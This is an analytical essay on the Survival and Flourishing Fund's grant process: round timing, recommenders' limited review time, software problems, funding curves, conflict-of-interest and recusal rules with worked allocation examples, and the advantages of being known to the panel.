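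Astralis Foundation is closer to SFF in the size of its grants. Its 2026 call had about $10 million to give away. It assessed applications as they came in, and expected to reply within four weeks and reach a final decision within eight. Astralis may have missed these targets, but it evidently thinks it can decide in less than half the time SFF takes.

SFF's reliance on temporary recommenders makes it harder to review applications on a rolling basis, because people who agree to serve for a single round could hardly be available all year. The Long-Term Future Fund had a standing team of managers who could review each application as it arrived. If SFF hired such a team, it would lose some of the variety it seeks by changing recommenders.

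SFF could halve the gap between deadlines and still use temporary recommenders by splitting its twelve recommenders into two panels of six, one for each half of the year. Each panel would have about half as many applications to skim. But each project would have fewer chances to find the one enthusiast it needs.

Suppose each recommender has an independent 10% chance of being excited about a particular project. The chance that at least one is excited is 72% with a panel of twelve and 47% with a panel of six. But an applicant who fails with the first panel of six can apply to the second, which brings the chance of success across both panels back to 72%, with both answers arriving within a year. Real recommenders share many opinions, so the drop from using a smaller panel would probably be less than these figures suggest.

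SFF ran two rounds a year for four years, when it had less money to distribute and probably fewer applications to handle. In 2026 it organised four panels, each with its own deadline. It can therefore run more than one round a year, at least if they are the size of the theme rounds, which had $2 to $4 million each.

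## How much time recommenders give each application

SFF takes about five months to evaluate main-round applications but asks each recommender for only 30 hours of work. Stein-Perlman reports this figure for 2026 and Mowshowitz describes it as the standard expectation, but both spent longer. The shortage of reading time underlies several complaints that seem to be about other things, such as the software or the unpredictable results.

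### From the first look to the final curve

In 2026, SFF asked recommenders to begin by spending one hour glancing at the top of each of 150 to 200 applications and scoring, from 0 to 4, how interested they were in investigating it. The round's rules require recommenders to skim every application that has a Speculation Grant, but not to evaluate each one completely, because their time is limited.

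Recommenders then claim some applications for deeper study. They may read the attachments, email someone who knows the work or call the applicant. Each recommender had to evaluate at least 50 applications in 2026. A commenter on the post *Lightcone Commons* who works on SFF's process said that an evaluation needs a marginal value function and some kind of note. SFF also asks recommenders to write some feedback for the organisations they evaluate.

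Recommenders in the 2024 round met three or four times, for three hours each time, according to Mowshowitz (2024) in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*. The software shows them where their curves differ most, which helps them choose what to discuss. They revise their curves between meetings, and SFF accepts no changes after the last meeting. In his first round in 2021, Mowshowitz noticed that recommenders eventually concentrated on decisions that could still change the allocation. An applicant who interests nobody early on therefore probably won't get a second look.

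### What 30 hours allows

The table shows how much time a recommender with 30 hours could give each application. The last row assumes that the 30 hours include the meetings and that recommenders met for as long in 2026 as in 2024.

| Use of time | Hours | Applications | Time for each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All the time, spread over the 2025 pool | 30 | 120 | 15 minutes |
| All the time, spread over the 2026 pool | 30 | 200 | 9 minutes |
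| First look in 2026 | 1 | 150–200 | 18–24 seconds |
| Required evaluations, with no time for anything else | 30 | 50 | 36 minutes |
| Required evaluations, after the first look and meetings | 17–20 | 50 | 20–24 minutes |

A recommender can divide the time unevenly. With 18.5 hours left after the first look and the meetings, they could spend 15 minutes on each of 40 applications and 51 minutes on each of the other ten. Those 51 minutes would allow a half-hour call and leave 21 minutes to read the application, write the note and draw the curve.

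Several recommenders look at each application, so the total attention it gets is greater than these figures. Twelve recommenders working 30 hours each, including meetings, provide 360 hours, or 1.8 hours per application in a pool of 200. If all twelve had to complete 50 evaluations each, each application would receive three on average. The same 600 evaluations would have averaged five per application in 2025.

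Compared with the money at stake, 360 hours is very little. The main round had a planned budget of $14 to $28 million, so recommenders would direct between $39,000 and $78,000 for each hour they spent.

Recommenders work longer than the 30 hours SFF asks for. Mowshowitz has always exceeded that figure, sometimes several times over. Stein-Perlman expected most of his colleagues to exceed it too, but wrongly thought he could stop at 30 hours himself. He still believes he could have made good recommendations in that time if SFF had let him choose how to use it. Recommenders have a reason to work longer, because Tallinn settles their budgets at the end and, according to Stein-Perlman, those who put in more time tend indirectly to get larger budgets.

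If SFF gives an unrealistically low estimate when recruiting, someone who can spare exactly 30 hours may accept and then have to rush, while someone willing to work 80 might have been a better choice. Habryka's platform gives its evaluators a higher estimate of at least 40 to 50 hours when they start and another 20 to 30 in each quarterly round, which comes to 120 to 170 hours over four rounds.

### What recommenders reported in 2021, 2024 and 2026

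Time was already short in 2021, when Mowshowitz's panel of six recommended $9.6 million. He wrote afterwards that recommenders investigated only some of the organisations, usually with one person spending a few hours on each. Some applicants received six- or seven-figure grants after remarkably little investigation. He thought better organisation could save only a little time, and he didn't blame wasted meetings. He couldn't have doubled his own hours, and he guessed that most of his colleagues couldn't have either.

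By 2024 the pool had more than doubled, to well over 100 applications, and their average quality had risen, but the time available was the same. Mowshowitz compared the work to "blitz chess". He read most applications once, looked at some of the links and documents, and moved on if the organisation seemed unlikely to meet his standard. For the more promising ones he emailed contacts or arranged a call, but he rarely spent more than 30 to 60 minutes on the phone and a similar amount on other research. He apologised to applicants with great projects whom he might have supported if he'd had longer to investigate.

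Two changes SFF made that year gave recommenders more work. The new Synthetic Mean Recommender averaged everyone's curves, so recommenders had a reason to rate even the applicants they didn't intend to fund. The separate tracks also made it harder to share research. Mowshowitz was in the three-person Freedom Track and could share research with only two colleagues, although all three had the whole pool of applicants to consider.

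The pool of applications grew again in 2026. Stein-Perlman, who thinks he read no application in full, would have preferred shorter applications that recommenders read themselves instead of relying on AI summaries. Mowshowitz already knew the process and many of the applicants but still felt very short of time. He kept extensive notes but could not keep track of over 200 applications, and he thought the process was "clearly breaking down". SFF had asked recommenders to go through the whole pool several times, which he found relatively unproductive, and to do many small tasks throughout the round.

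Mowshowitz also reported that the tools were better than before, that the AI tools helped a lot, and that changes SFF made during the round were already saving time. He objected that many more easy improvements remained.

These accounts come from only two people, one of whom has served repeatedly, so they can't show how much time a typical recommender spends. But the arithmetic supports them, since the application pool grew by about two-thirds between 2025 and 2026 and SFF still asked recommenders for 30 hours.

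### The software and SFC's corrections

A clumsy interface takes up much more of a recommender's time when there are 200 applications to open than when there are five. Stein-Perlman found it hard to move between applications, and the software often showed him information he didn't want. The text-formatting buttons didn't work in his browser, and applications with special characters in their names wouldn't open at first. He also complained of confusing names, lost notes and a bug that initially made it impossible to complete the first look.

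Ethan, the head of SFC, responded to the complaint that the work took much more than 30 hours. He said that recommenders had about 80 more proposals to skim than in 2025, and that the rest of the required work was unchanged. If skimming a proposal takes a minute, the extra proposals would add only an hour and 20 minutes, so most of the excess must have come from work that recommenders also had to do in 2025.

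He also corrected the statement that every recommender evaluates every application. Recommenders had to skim all of them but form opinions on only 50. The correction is fair, although Stein-Perlman had given that minimum in a footnote, as an example of work he wouldn't have chosen to do if he had only 30 hours.

Stein-Perlman had complained of a lack of division of labour and of poor tools for dividing the work. Ethan pointed out that recommenders used the software to mark their interests and claim proposals, so they did divide some of the work. But claiming proposals divides only the research, and each recommender still has to skim the whole pool and draw their own curves. Ethan's reply also doesn't settle whether the tools were poor.

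The short names are still confusing even though, as Ethan clarified, people assigned them rather than an AI. He explained that it's hard to find distinctive short names when so many organisations have similar names. The software often hid the applicant's chosen name, so a recommender with 18 seconds for each application could easily have mistaken one organisation for another.

Ethan's answer about the bug is more convincing. The bug he knew of affected three proposals, and SFC fixed it within a day of hearing about it. It did stop recommenders from finishing the task, as Stein-Perlman said, but only briefly.

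The lost notes are more serious. Stein-Perlman wrote that the software usually saved his changes but regularly deleted some. Ethan checked SFC's log of every edit and found four damaged notes. One had reverted to an earlier version and three had lost part of their text. He offered to send the differences so that Stein-Perlman could restore the notes.

If Stein-Perlman wrote one note for each of the 50 required evaluations, the software damaged 8% of them. That is enough to make a user distrust the software, even if "regularly" suggests a higher rate. The log may also miss text lost before it was saved, and Ethan gave no figures for other recommenders. Mowshowitz had a similar problem in 2021, when his notes on the applicant PrivateARPA somehow weren't saved. He worried that he had then relied too much on others' impressions and wrongly decided not to fund it.

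Stein-Perlman wrote that SFF apparently didn't interview its users. Ethan said that it did, but that more interviews would be valuable. His reply doesn't rebut the related charge that SFF gave recommenders untested software, and he admitted that SFC doesn't consistently produce excellent, bug-free software. He pointed out that recommenders can report bugs in Slack channels and that meetings start with time for technical problems, but both measures rely on busy recommenders to find the bugs during the round.

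### Curves that don't match their authors' views

Ethan's reply didn't address one of the more important complaints, that some recommenders' curves misrepresented their views. The algorithm uses only the curves, so a recommender can study an applicant carefully and still direct the wrong amount of money to it.

SFF has changed how recommenders draw the curves that show the value of each additional dollar to an applicant. In 2021, they set the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bent between the two. Mowshowitz found it hard to express the view that an organisation should get $200,000 and nothing more. If he ended the curve at $200,000, the organisation would probably receive less, but if he ended it at $400,000, it might receive much more than he intended. By 2024, recommenders could build a curve from several straight lines,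 which made such views easy to express.

Recommenders still had trouble in 2026. Stein-Perlman describes a smart, experienced colleague whose curves all reached zero by $1.7 million, implying that no applicant could do any good with more than that. After he questioned this, the colleague extended some of the curves. A recommender from the round commented that they might be this colleague, and that their choice had made more sense in context.

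A ceiling of $1.7 million is close to SFF's largest recommendation in 2025, which was about $2 million, but the point where a curve ends can also affect much smaller grants. Suppose a recommender values the first dollar at 10 and draws a straight line down to zero at $1.7 million. The line passes through 5 at $850,000. If it ended at $3.4 million instead, it would pass through 7.5 at $850,000, and the applicant would rank higher in the competition for the next dollar.

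Stein-Perlman says most of the errors were subtler, and he was especially worried about matching pledges. SFF explained the details only at the very end of the process, and he expects that several recommenders left the settings at their defaults. He says he gives no evidence for this, though he believes nearly everyone agrees that the arrangement is a mess. SFF could check by counting how many recommenders never changed the defaults. It could also tell recommenders in plain words what their curves imply, for example "you would give this applicant nothing beyond $1.7 million", and ask them to confirm it.

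### Research staff and narrower assignments

In 2021, Mowshowitz proposed that paid assistants do some of the work. They would investigate every organisation before the recommenders started, put the main facts into a consistent format, and look more deeply at applicants who might receive large grants. They would also answer recommenders' questions, check facts, arrange calls and look for mistakes in the notes.

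Paying assistants to research applications would cost little compared with the grants. If assistants charged $75 an hour and spent three hours on each of 200 applications, their 600 hours of work would cost $45,000, or between 0.16% and 0.32% of the main round's planned budget for 2026. SFF asks for 360 hours from all twelve recommenders combined.

Mowshowitz saw a risk that assistants might steer decisions towards projects whose merits they can easily assess. For instance, a proposal in abstract mathematics could suffer if an assistant can't evaluate the mathematics. He still hoped that the extra research would outweigh this risk.

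SFF seems to have relied more on software than on assistants. The commenter who works on its process counted five to ten uses of AI in the 2026 round, including a tool that checks recommenders' notes for seven features of useful past notes and suggests improvements. AI could probably also do much of the research on Mowshowitz's list, such as compiling an organisation's history. A summary of an application is less useful, because it repeats the applicant's claims without checking them. In 2026 Mowshowitz still thought that better software and better use of AI and human assistance could have made recommenders much more efficient and their work much less unpleasant.

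SFF could also ask recommenders to look at fewer applications. In a 2026 conversation that Austin Chen published as *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka, who helped to build the S-process, criticised SFF for wanting every recommender to read every application. He would let them specialise, so that someone who knows nothing about biodefence could ignore biodefence projects. SFF actually requires only a skim, but even that takes time. If twelve recommenders each give an application one minute, they spend 12 minutes in total, which would be enough for one member of staff to read it properly and direct it to the right people.

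SFF has a reason to prefer having twelve recommenders glance at each application. An applicant needs only one enthusiast, and staff may not be able to predict who that will be. For example, an unusual project might appeal to someone outside its field. But recommenders are less likely to notice that appeal in 18 seconds, which weakens the argument.

Habryka's platform has dropped the requirement to look at every application, and Mowshowitz planned to ignore most applications outside his main interests when evaluating for it. The recommender who had endorsed Stein-Perlman's criticisms later commented on his post that the new platform had resolved many of these problems, but didn't say which ones.

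### Unpredictable results and short memories

Results are hard for applicants to predict because they depend on who reads an application and for how long. SFF acknowledges in its general answers to applicants (2026) that each round's outcome varies with its reviewers, and it encourages rejected organisations to reapply because different people will probably see the application. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a project is bad, and may mean only that nobody on the panel had time to become interested. Stein-Perlman considers unpredictability one of SFF's less important faults, since SFF provides only a small part of the field's funding.

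Applicants can adapt to some extent by putting the project's purpose and strongest evidence at the top of the application. The first look covers only that part, and a recommender who isn't interested by then may not read further.

The lack of continuity is harder for an applicant to overcome. Stein-Perlman complains that SFF has no institutional knowledge and that nobody is responsible for following an organisation from year to year. In *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, he contrasts this with a foundation, where a staff member can keep track of a grantee, advise it and explain how the funder sees it.

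A commenter who appeared to speak for SFC called this an overstatement. The commenter wrote that three to six members of a panel of six to twelve have typically served before, and that SFC's paid staff and 30 to 40 Speculators also remain between rounds. That refutes the claim that SFF has no institutional knowledge. But if three to six of twelve recommenders are returning, half to three-quarters are new, which fits Stein-Perlman's remark that most have never done the job before. He adds that they get little training and, by default, no access to what professional grantmakers know about the applicants.

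A returning recommender may remember an organisation but isn't responsible for it, and has no duty to find out what it did with last year's money. Speculators have some reason to follow the organisations they fund, because SFF adjusts speculators' budgets after recommenders evaluate those grants, but that reason weakens once the round is over.

Suppose an organisation received $300,000 in 2025 to hire three researchers and applied again in 2026. A new recommender would need to know whether it hired them and what they produced. The organisation can describe this in its application, but checking it could take most of the 20 to 24 minutes available.

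SFF could have one staff member write a short update on each returning grantee, and show it to recommenders alongside notes from earlier rounds. Lightcone Commons plans to let evaluators see past comments whose authors have shared them widely. However, recommenders in a hurry may copy an earlier verdict from old notes. Mowshowitz saw this in 2021, when recommenders with little time relied on existing impressions and previous results. Showing recommenders the factual update first, and the old opinions only after they have drawn a curve, would reduce that risk.

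## How declared conflicts of interest are handled

Recommenders have about 20 minutes for each required evaluation, so they depend heavily on what they already know about an applicant. The people who know an organisation best are often its staff, or their friends and former colleagues. AI safety is a small field, so a panel will often include someone with a personal tie to an applicant.

### The rule and the vote

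After his first round as a recommender, in the second half of 2021, Mowshowitz gave the fullest public account of how SFF handles such ties. Each recommender looked through the list of applicants and declared any conflicts of interest. The panel voted on all of them at its first meeting, and voted again if a new one came up later. A recused recommender could answer colleagues' questions about the applicant but could not otherwise join the discussion or give the applicant any money.

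This procedure relies on recommenders to declare their own conflicts and on their colleagues to judge them. Mowshowitz doesn't mention how large a majority the panel needed, whether recommenders voted on their own conflicts, or what anyone could do about a conflict that a colleague hadn't declared.

SFF doesn't state its conflict rule on the public pages where an applicant would expect to find it. Its general FAQ, last updated in March 2026, has no entry on conflicts of interest. In its announcement for the 2026 round, SFF tells recommenders that they may invite organisations to apply, but gives no conflict rule. SFF may give recommenders a written policy in private, but applicants can't find out which ties count as conflicts or whether panels still vote as they did in 2021.

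SFF could publish its rule with little effort. Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, has a public conflict policy that covers both perceived and actual conflicts. The policy applies to hiring and purchasing as well as grants. Open Philanthropy also acknowledges that staff members' connections can give them useful context.

A written rule would also have to cover features that SFF has added since 2021. For example, SFF didn't explain in its 2024 announcement what happens to the Synthetic Mean Recommender's average when a recommender is recused. Suppose 11 recommenders value an applicant's next dollar at 6 on average, and the twelfth has a conflict. If the software leaves the twelfth out, the mean is 6. If it counts the missing curve as zero, the mean drops to 5.5, and the conflict puts the applicant at a disadvantage. If the twelfth had already valued that dollar at 12 and the software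 keeps the curve, the mean rises to 6.5, and the recused recommender still helps to fund the applicant.

### Lightcone and Median in 2021

Mowshowitz reported recusing himself twice, once over the Median Foundation. He thought that recusal was completely necessary but didn't describe his tie to the foundation. The foundation is not in SFF's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), which lists most of the grants from that round, so it probably received nothing.

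The other concerned Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong. Mowshowitz often wrote on the forum, knew the staff well and had a close friend among them. At first he wasn't sure he needed to step aside, but on reflection he agreed with the decision. One reason was that Lightcone planned to provide offices, meals and practical help to people whose work it considered important, a group he at least partly belonged to.

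He also believed that his recusal had cost Lightcone a decent amount of money. That is plausible, because recommenders in 2021 had more money than projects they wanted to fund. But he gave no figure, and he conceded that he couldn't be confident what he would have done as a complete outsider. If other recommenders gave more in his absence, Lightcone lost less than he would have given.

Lightcone still did well in the round. SFF lists recommendations of $380,000 from Tallinn and $500,000 from the Casey and Family Foundation, and the $880,000 total was the fifth largest on the list. The $500,000 was the foundation's only grant on the list, so it may reflect the donor's preference more than the panel's.

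Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, was one of the six recommenders in that round. SFF doesn't state which recommenders were recused from which applicants, and the grant is not evidence that Habryka took part in the decision. Running an organisation is a clearer conflict than friendship, so a panel that recused Mowshowitz over friendships is very unlikely to have let Habryka fund his own organisation. If both were recused, the other four recommenders could still have funded Lightcone.

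Besides his tie to Lightcone, Habryka was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which received $1,417,000, the largest grant of the round. Lightcone and the Long-Term Future Fund together received about 24% of the money. Habryka had also served in the previous round, for which SFF's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1,055,000 for LessWrong and $675,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund. He may have stepped aside from all four decisions, but SFF's lists do not show whether he did.

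SFF could fix this by disclosing recusals without naming anyone. Its lists already mark disowned grants with asterisks, and another symbol could show how many recommenders were recused. On a small panel with several named members, readers might sometimes guess who was recused, but mostly when the tie was already public.

### What recusal does to the money

Mowshowitz thought recusal mattered less than people might expect. The panel doesn't vote on grants, so if one recommender can't fund an applicant, another often will. A recused recommender can still affect the result.

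Recommenders A, B and C have $300,000 each, and applicants X, Y and Z can each use $300,000. The table shows how much good each recommender thinks a dollar would do, and these values stay the same until the applicant has its $300,000.

| Recommender | X | Y | Z |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 8 |

As at SFF, the algorithm spends from each recommender's budget in turn. With no conflicts, A funds X, B funds Y and C funds Z, so all three applicants get $300,000.

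Now suppose A has a conflict of interest with X and may not fund it. A's next choice is Y, which B is already funding, and A and B fill it with $150,000 each. By then C has put $150,000 into Z. B moves on to X, while A joins C in funding Z, and A and C fill it by adding $75,000 each. Every recommender has now spent $225,000. A and C have nobody left to fund, but B gives another $75,000 to X, bringing X's total to $150,000. The remaining $150,000 goes unspent.

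Recusal has cut X's grant in half. A has given X nothing, but X's remaining $150,000 still depends on what A thinks of Y, because A's support for Y lets B give more to X. If A considered Y worthless, B would have to put $225,000 into Y, with C supplying the rest, and would have only $75,000 left for X.

The order of A's preferences matters too. If A slightly prefers Z to Y, A and C fill Z first, and all three recommenders share the second half of Y's funding. B spends $200,000 on Y and has $100,000 left for X.

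| Situation | X receives | Y receives | Z receives | Unspent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No conflict | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| A may not fund X and prefers Y to Z | $150,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| A may not fund X and prefers Z to Y | $100,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| A may not fund X and values Y at zero | $75,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $225,000 |

If A prefers Z but claims to prefer Y, X gets an extra $50,000. A's colleagues would have trouble spotting this, because A has no conflict with Y or Z and is entitled to an opinion on both.

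Mowshowitz noticed the same mechanism in 2021. Several recommenders would often agree that an organisation deserved money, and whichever of them paid for it had less left for other priorities. Towards the end of the round, the recommenders could see roughly what the final grants would be and how changing their curves would affect those grants. Mowshowitz wrote that there were many opportunities to act strategically, but he felt strongly that he and his colleagues had tried not to use them.

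He also thought that a recommender who went too far could lose much of their budget and any chance of a future invitation. This is a real deterrent because Tallinn decides the budgets, but someone has to notice. In a round with twelve recommenders and 200 applicants, a recused recommender would find it harder than A does to predict the effect of a false ranking, and Tallinn or a colleague would find the false ranking harder to detect.

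### What would close the gap

SFF could calculate X's grant as if A were not on the panel. In the example, the software would ignore all of A's curves and divide A's $300,000 equally between B and C, giving them $450,000 each. B would fill Y and give the remaining $150,000 to X, while C would fill Z. X would get $150,000 regardless of what A thought of Y and Z. X also gets $150,000 under ordinary recusal, but only because of the numbers used in this example.

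The computing would be easy, because the S-process already simulates many ways of dividing the money. Combining the results would be harder, because SFF would need a separate calculation for every applicant with a conflict, and the resulting grants might add up to more than the budget. SFF would also have to decide whose simulated budget pays for those grants. Recommenders already struggle to understand how their curves become grants, and this would make the process harder to follow.

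SFF would lose far more than it gained if it took the simpler step of keeping anyone with a conflict off the panel. It would lose all 50 of that person's required evaluations to prevent possible bias in one. It would also struggle to find twelve people who know the field well and have no ties to any of 200 applicants.

Neither change would stop A from influencing B in conversation. SFF could reduce this influence by having recused recommenders answer questions in writing, where the whole panel can see the answers. Colleagues would still get the facts, and anyone who thought an answer argued for funding could object. This would take a little extra time, but only for questions about applicants with whom a recommender has a conflict.

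### Whether recusal is too weak or too strong

The Long-Term Future Fund argued publicly about the same problem. Habryka's *Request for Feedback* (2020) contains a draft conflict policy for the fund, which he wrote with other fund members and staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The draft covered personal ties, since a separate general policy covered financial and professional ones.

| Fund member's tie to the applicant | What the draft required |
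|---|---|
| Romantic or sexual relationship, current or ended less than a year ago | Recusal |
| Close family relationship | Recusal |
| Substantial past relationship that ended more than a year ago | Public disclosure if the member still takes part |
| Shared home | Public disclosure if the member still takes part |
| Very close friend or partner works for the applicant | Public disclosure if the member still takes part |
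| Close friendship, with about four hours a month spent together | Disclosure |
| Ordinary friendship | Nothing |

Under these draft rules, Mowshowitz could probably have voted on Lightcone as long as the fund disclosed the friendship. SFF's panel was stricter with him than the rules would have required.

Some commenters thought the draft was too lax. One wanted recusal for any close friendship or active collaboration. Another thought Habryka's idea of recusal was too weak, and pointed out that a US Supreme Court justice who recuses takes no part in the debate or the vote. This commenter argued that the policy has achieved nothing if people with large conflicts still make the decision in practice.

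That objection also applies to SFF. Recused recommenders can't give the applicant money, which is a bigger restriction than having to keep quiet, but they stay on the panel and can answer questions about the applicant. A colleague may not want to reject a project that matters to someone they will work with for months. Mowshowitz recalled that the 2021 panel had a cooperative spirit, and that recommenders gave up on several applicants because colleagues thought those applicants were harmful, even though each recommender was free to fund them. If colleagues' opinions carry that much weight, a recused recommender's views may matter even when the recommender says little. Nobody has reported that this affected the Lightcone decision.

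Habryka defended the draft, arguing that recusal removes the best-informed judge. The fund's members worked part-time and could spend at most about an hour together on a grant. Usually only one or two of them knew enough about a project to assess it, and they were also the most likely to have a tie to it. If they stepped aside, the others would either turn down good projects or vote based only on how much they trusted the recused member's word. He also worried that recusal would punish organisations for working with grantmakers, and grantmakers for getting to know the organisations they found exciting.

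A commenter replied that recusal seemed to have minimal downsides, because the other members could still vote for the grant and the recused member could still provide information. The commenter also thought it was an advantage that the others would have to investigate more carefully. Habryka answered that in his experience, people stopped arguing for a grant once they were recused, and the fund became much less likely to make it.

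Habryka's argument is weaker for SFF than for the Long-Term Future Fund, because SFF's panel is larger and an applicant needs the support of only one recommender with money to spend, not a committee. Recusal does little harm when several other recommenders like the project, as they may have done with Lightcone, but it does more when only someone close to the project understands why it is good. If each application gets three evaluations on average, as in 2026, losing one is serious, and colleagues with 20 minutes can't easily replace what an insider knows. Recusal may also remove an applicant's keenest supporter, which matters because SFF's system rewards strong enthusiasm.

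Even so, when a recommender runs an applicant organisation or is related to someone who does, SFF has good reason to bar that recommender from funding it. The money belongs to Tallinn, who can't check every grant for favours. The recommender can still explain the project to colleagues.

Friendships are harder to judge, and disclosure would be a reasonable alternative to recusal if SFF published its reasoning, as the Long-Term Future Fund did. Before Habryka drafted the policy, that fund's members recorded possible conflicts in a shared spreadsheet, and the others decided whether the person should withdraw from voting. If that person's vote had mattered to a grant, the fund described the tie in its published explanation, and sometimes a member with less of a conflict added a second assessment. SFF's lists give an amount and a brief purpose, most often "General support", so if they also disclosed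 a friendship, readers could not judge whether it had affected the decision. SFF therefore has more reason than the Long-Term Future Fund to use recusal for close friendships.

The fund had two other safeguards that Mowshowitz doesn't describe at SFF. Any member could record a colleague's suspected conflict in the spreadsheet, and any member could veto a grant. SFF's recommenders can't block one another's grants. According to SFF, in the first half of 2021 each recommender could keep a grant off the list of those the round endorsed, but a funder could still make the grant. The next panel unanimously gave up that power because recommenders felt that not using it would look like approval. If an SFF recommender fails to declare a tie, colleagues can therefore argue against the grant or disown it, but only Tallinn can stop it.

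### People outside the panel

The procedure Mowshowitz described covers only recommenders, but Tallinn can also decide on grants himself. In 2023, he gave $1 million to the physicist Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the round had finished, and the S-process later recommended $223,000. If Tallinn favoured people he knows, that would be a different problem from a recommender favouring friends, because he is spending his own money. It would still matter to applicants who expect an even contest, but SFF tells them that Tallinn can depart from the results.

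SFF's advisers are closer to the recommenders' position, because they help run a process that distributes another person's money. The researcher Andrew Critch was one of two fund advisers named on SFF's website in 2021. He also sat on the board of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports university research groups. In the first half of that year, SFF listed $898,000 for Critch's own work at the University of California, Berkeley, and BERI was the receiving charity for about another $1.15 million. The recommenders evaluated these applications, and the round's two funders, Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, settled the final amounts. SFF's list doesn't indicate that Critch influenced any of these decisions. But another member of BERI's board stayed out of SFF's operations and evaluations entirely, and thought taking part would be a major conflict of interest. SFF should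 therefore state publicly what its advisers may do when they or their organisations apply.

Speculators have the most room to act on a conflict, because each can approve a grant alone, without a meeting or a vote. SFF lets Speculators remain anonymous, so an applicant's competitors may have no way to know who supported that applicant. Neither the 2026 announcement nor the general FAQ contains a conflict rule for Speculators. The Speculator Instructions and FAQ, which SFF refers them to for details of how to approve a grant, may contain one.

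Large sums can depend on these approvals. In 2024, Lightcone had $420,000 in Speculation Grants out of a final recommendation of $513,500. The panel of recommenders endorsed more than the Speculators had given, so it provided a check in that case. The panel can't provide a check when a Speculation Grant exceeds its recommendation, because the applicant keeps the difference. The projects SFF listed in 2024 had about $4.84 million in Speculation Grants, $0.85 million of which (18%) exceeded the panel's recommendations. Speculators may simply have judged those projects differently, and nothing suggests that personal ties explain the excess.

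SFF's system for refilling budgets discourages favouritism somewhat, since a Speculator gets no refill for a grant that the recommenders consider worthless. But a friend's project would already have the money by the time the recommenders judged the grant, and a Speculator who doesn't expect to make many more grants has little use for a refill.

SFF could require Speculators to state on the approval form whether they have a tie to the applicant, and to get a second Speculator's approval if they do. With about 40 Speculators, most applicants could probably find one without a tie. The second approval might delay an urgent grant by a few days, but Speculators without a tie could still approve grants alone.

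## Advantages of being known to the recommenders

Recusal deals with close ties, such as running an applicant organisation or having a close friend on its staff. Most ties in a small field are weaker and don't normally lead to recusal, but they can still help an applicant. For example, a recommender may have met an applicant's staff at a conference, followed its research for years or heard a trusted colleague praise its director.

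### How acquaintance helps

After the 2021 round, Mowshowitz listed ten things an organisation could do to get more money from the S-process. One was to "associate with insiders without generating clear conflicts of interest". He was describing what worked, and he said it wasn't what he would prefer organisations to do.

People who know insiders find out that SFF exists and what makes an application succeed. Mowshowitz thought recommenders should seek out people who lacked this knowledge, since SFF would otherwise reward skill at looking for money. He recruited one applicant, Emergent Ventures India, once he realised he was allowed to. But recommenders can only invite organisations they have heard of. SFF also doesn't give applicants individual guidance, so those who know a past recommender can get advice that others can't.

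Recommenders also save time when they know the people behind a project, or trust someone who does, because they can skip much of the checking. Mowshowitz writes that he knew no one at Ought, a non-profit that was building AI tools for researchers, and at first thought its work was harmful. Several colleagues supported it, apparently in large part because they knew the people involved. He eventually decided that Ought was probably worthwhile and stopped opposing it, although he was still unsure what it did.

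Finally, recommenders were more comfortable with people from their own community. Most of the 2021 panel thought in effective altruist terms, and Mowshowitz noticed that organisations with credible links to the movement got the benefit of the doubt. Recommenders expected them to stick to approved causes and avoid anything alarming.

A reputation can also hurt an applicant. According to Mowshowitz, a vague sentence questioning an organisation's competence could do it considerable harm, and some applicants made recommenders uneasy because of their past conduct or associates. He thought this kept out some bad actors but wasn't "a robust justice system". Applicants with no friends on the panel have nobody there to respond to such doubts.

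These advantages probably mattered more by 2024. In 2021 the panel had money to spare, so a grant to a familiar organisation didn't usually take money away from an unfamiliar one. In 2024, Mowshowitz expected to run out of money before he had funded everything he was excited about. He was most confident when someone he trusted was working on a project or vouching for it, or when he could verify a major accomplishment. He admitted that this created an insider-outsider problem, which he tried to correct for, but he thought he probably hadn't done enough.

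Fame helped applicants less than personal trust did. Mowshowitz tried to favour organisations that other funders would find hard to understand, and gave less weight to large grants for METR, which tests advanced AI models, because it could raise money elsewhere. He also held back on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, because its needs exceeded his budget. He served on the three-person Freedom Track, which recommended $2,000 for METR and $54,000 for the institute.

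Explaining the process publicly can help outsiders, and Mowshowitz gave this as a reason for publishing his advice in 2021. Three years later he saw many applicants asking for far more than they had ever spent and linking themselves to credible people, tactics much like those his post had said would work. He had to adjust his ratings to account for applicants who were gaming the system. When anyone can learn to write an impressive application, recommenders have more reason to rely on the word of people they trust.

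### What the share going to familiar groups can show

Mowshowitz reported that most of the $9.6 million recommended in 2021 went to organisations with explicit effective altruism branding in their application titles. His count included Lightcone, which received about 9% of the total, so a stricter count might fall below half. He disagreed deeply with the movement but praised his fellow recommenders' conduct.

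An organisation's branding is only a rough guide to whether recommenders know the people there. A recommender may know nobody at an organisation with "effective altruism" in its name but have several former colleagues at one with a neutral name. Some of the money also went to the Long-Term Future Fund, whose grantees the recommenders may never have met.

Even an exact count of grants to familiar organisations wouldn't prove favouritism, because the count also depends on who applies. If 120 organisations apply and the recommenders know people at 80 of them, most of the grants could go to familiar organisations without any favouritism.

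| Invented result | Known applicants funded | Unknown applicants funded | Share of grants to known applicants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same success rate | 40 of 80 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 67% |
| Different success rates | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 80% |

In the top row, known applicants receive two-thirds of the grants but are no more likely to succeed than other applicants. In the bottom row, they are twice as likely to succeed. This could be due to favouritism, but known applicants might have better projects, or recommenders might be better at spotting the good projects among them.

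SFF could start to separate these explanations by comparing how different recommenders rank the same applicant. If those who know the staff regularly rank a project higher than those who don't, the project's quality can't explain the difference. SFF would only need to add a checkbox to each evaluation for "I know someone at this organisation", and the main round's required evaluations would provide about 600 observations a year. The comparison should use rankings because recommenders don't score on a common scale, so one who gives an 8 may be less enthusiastic than another who gives a 5.

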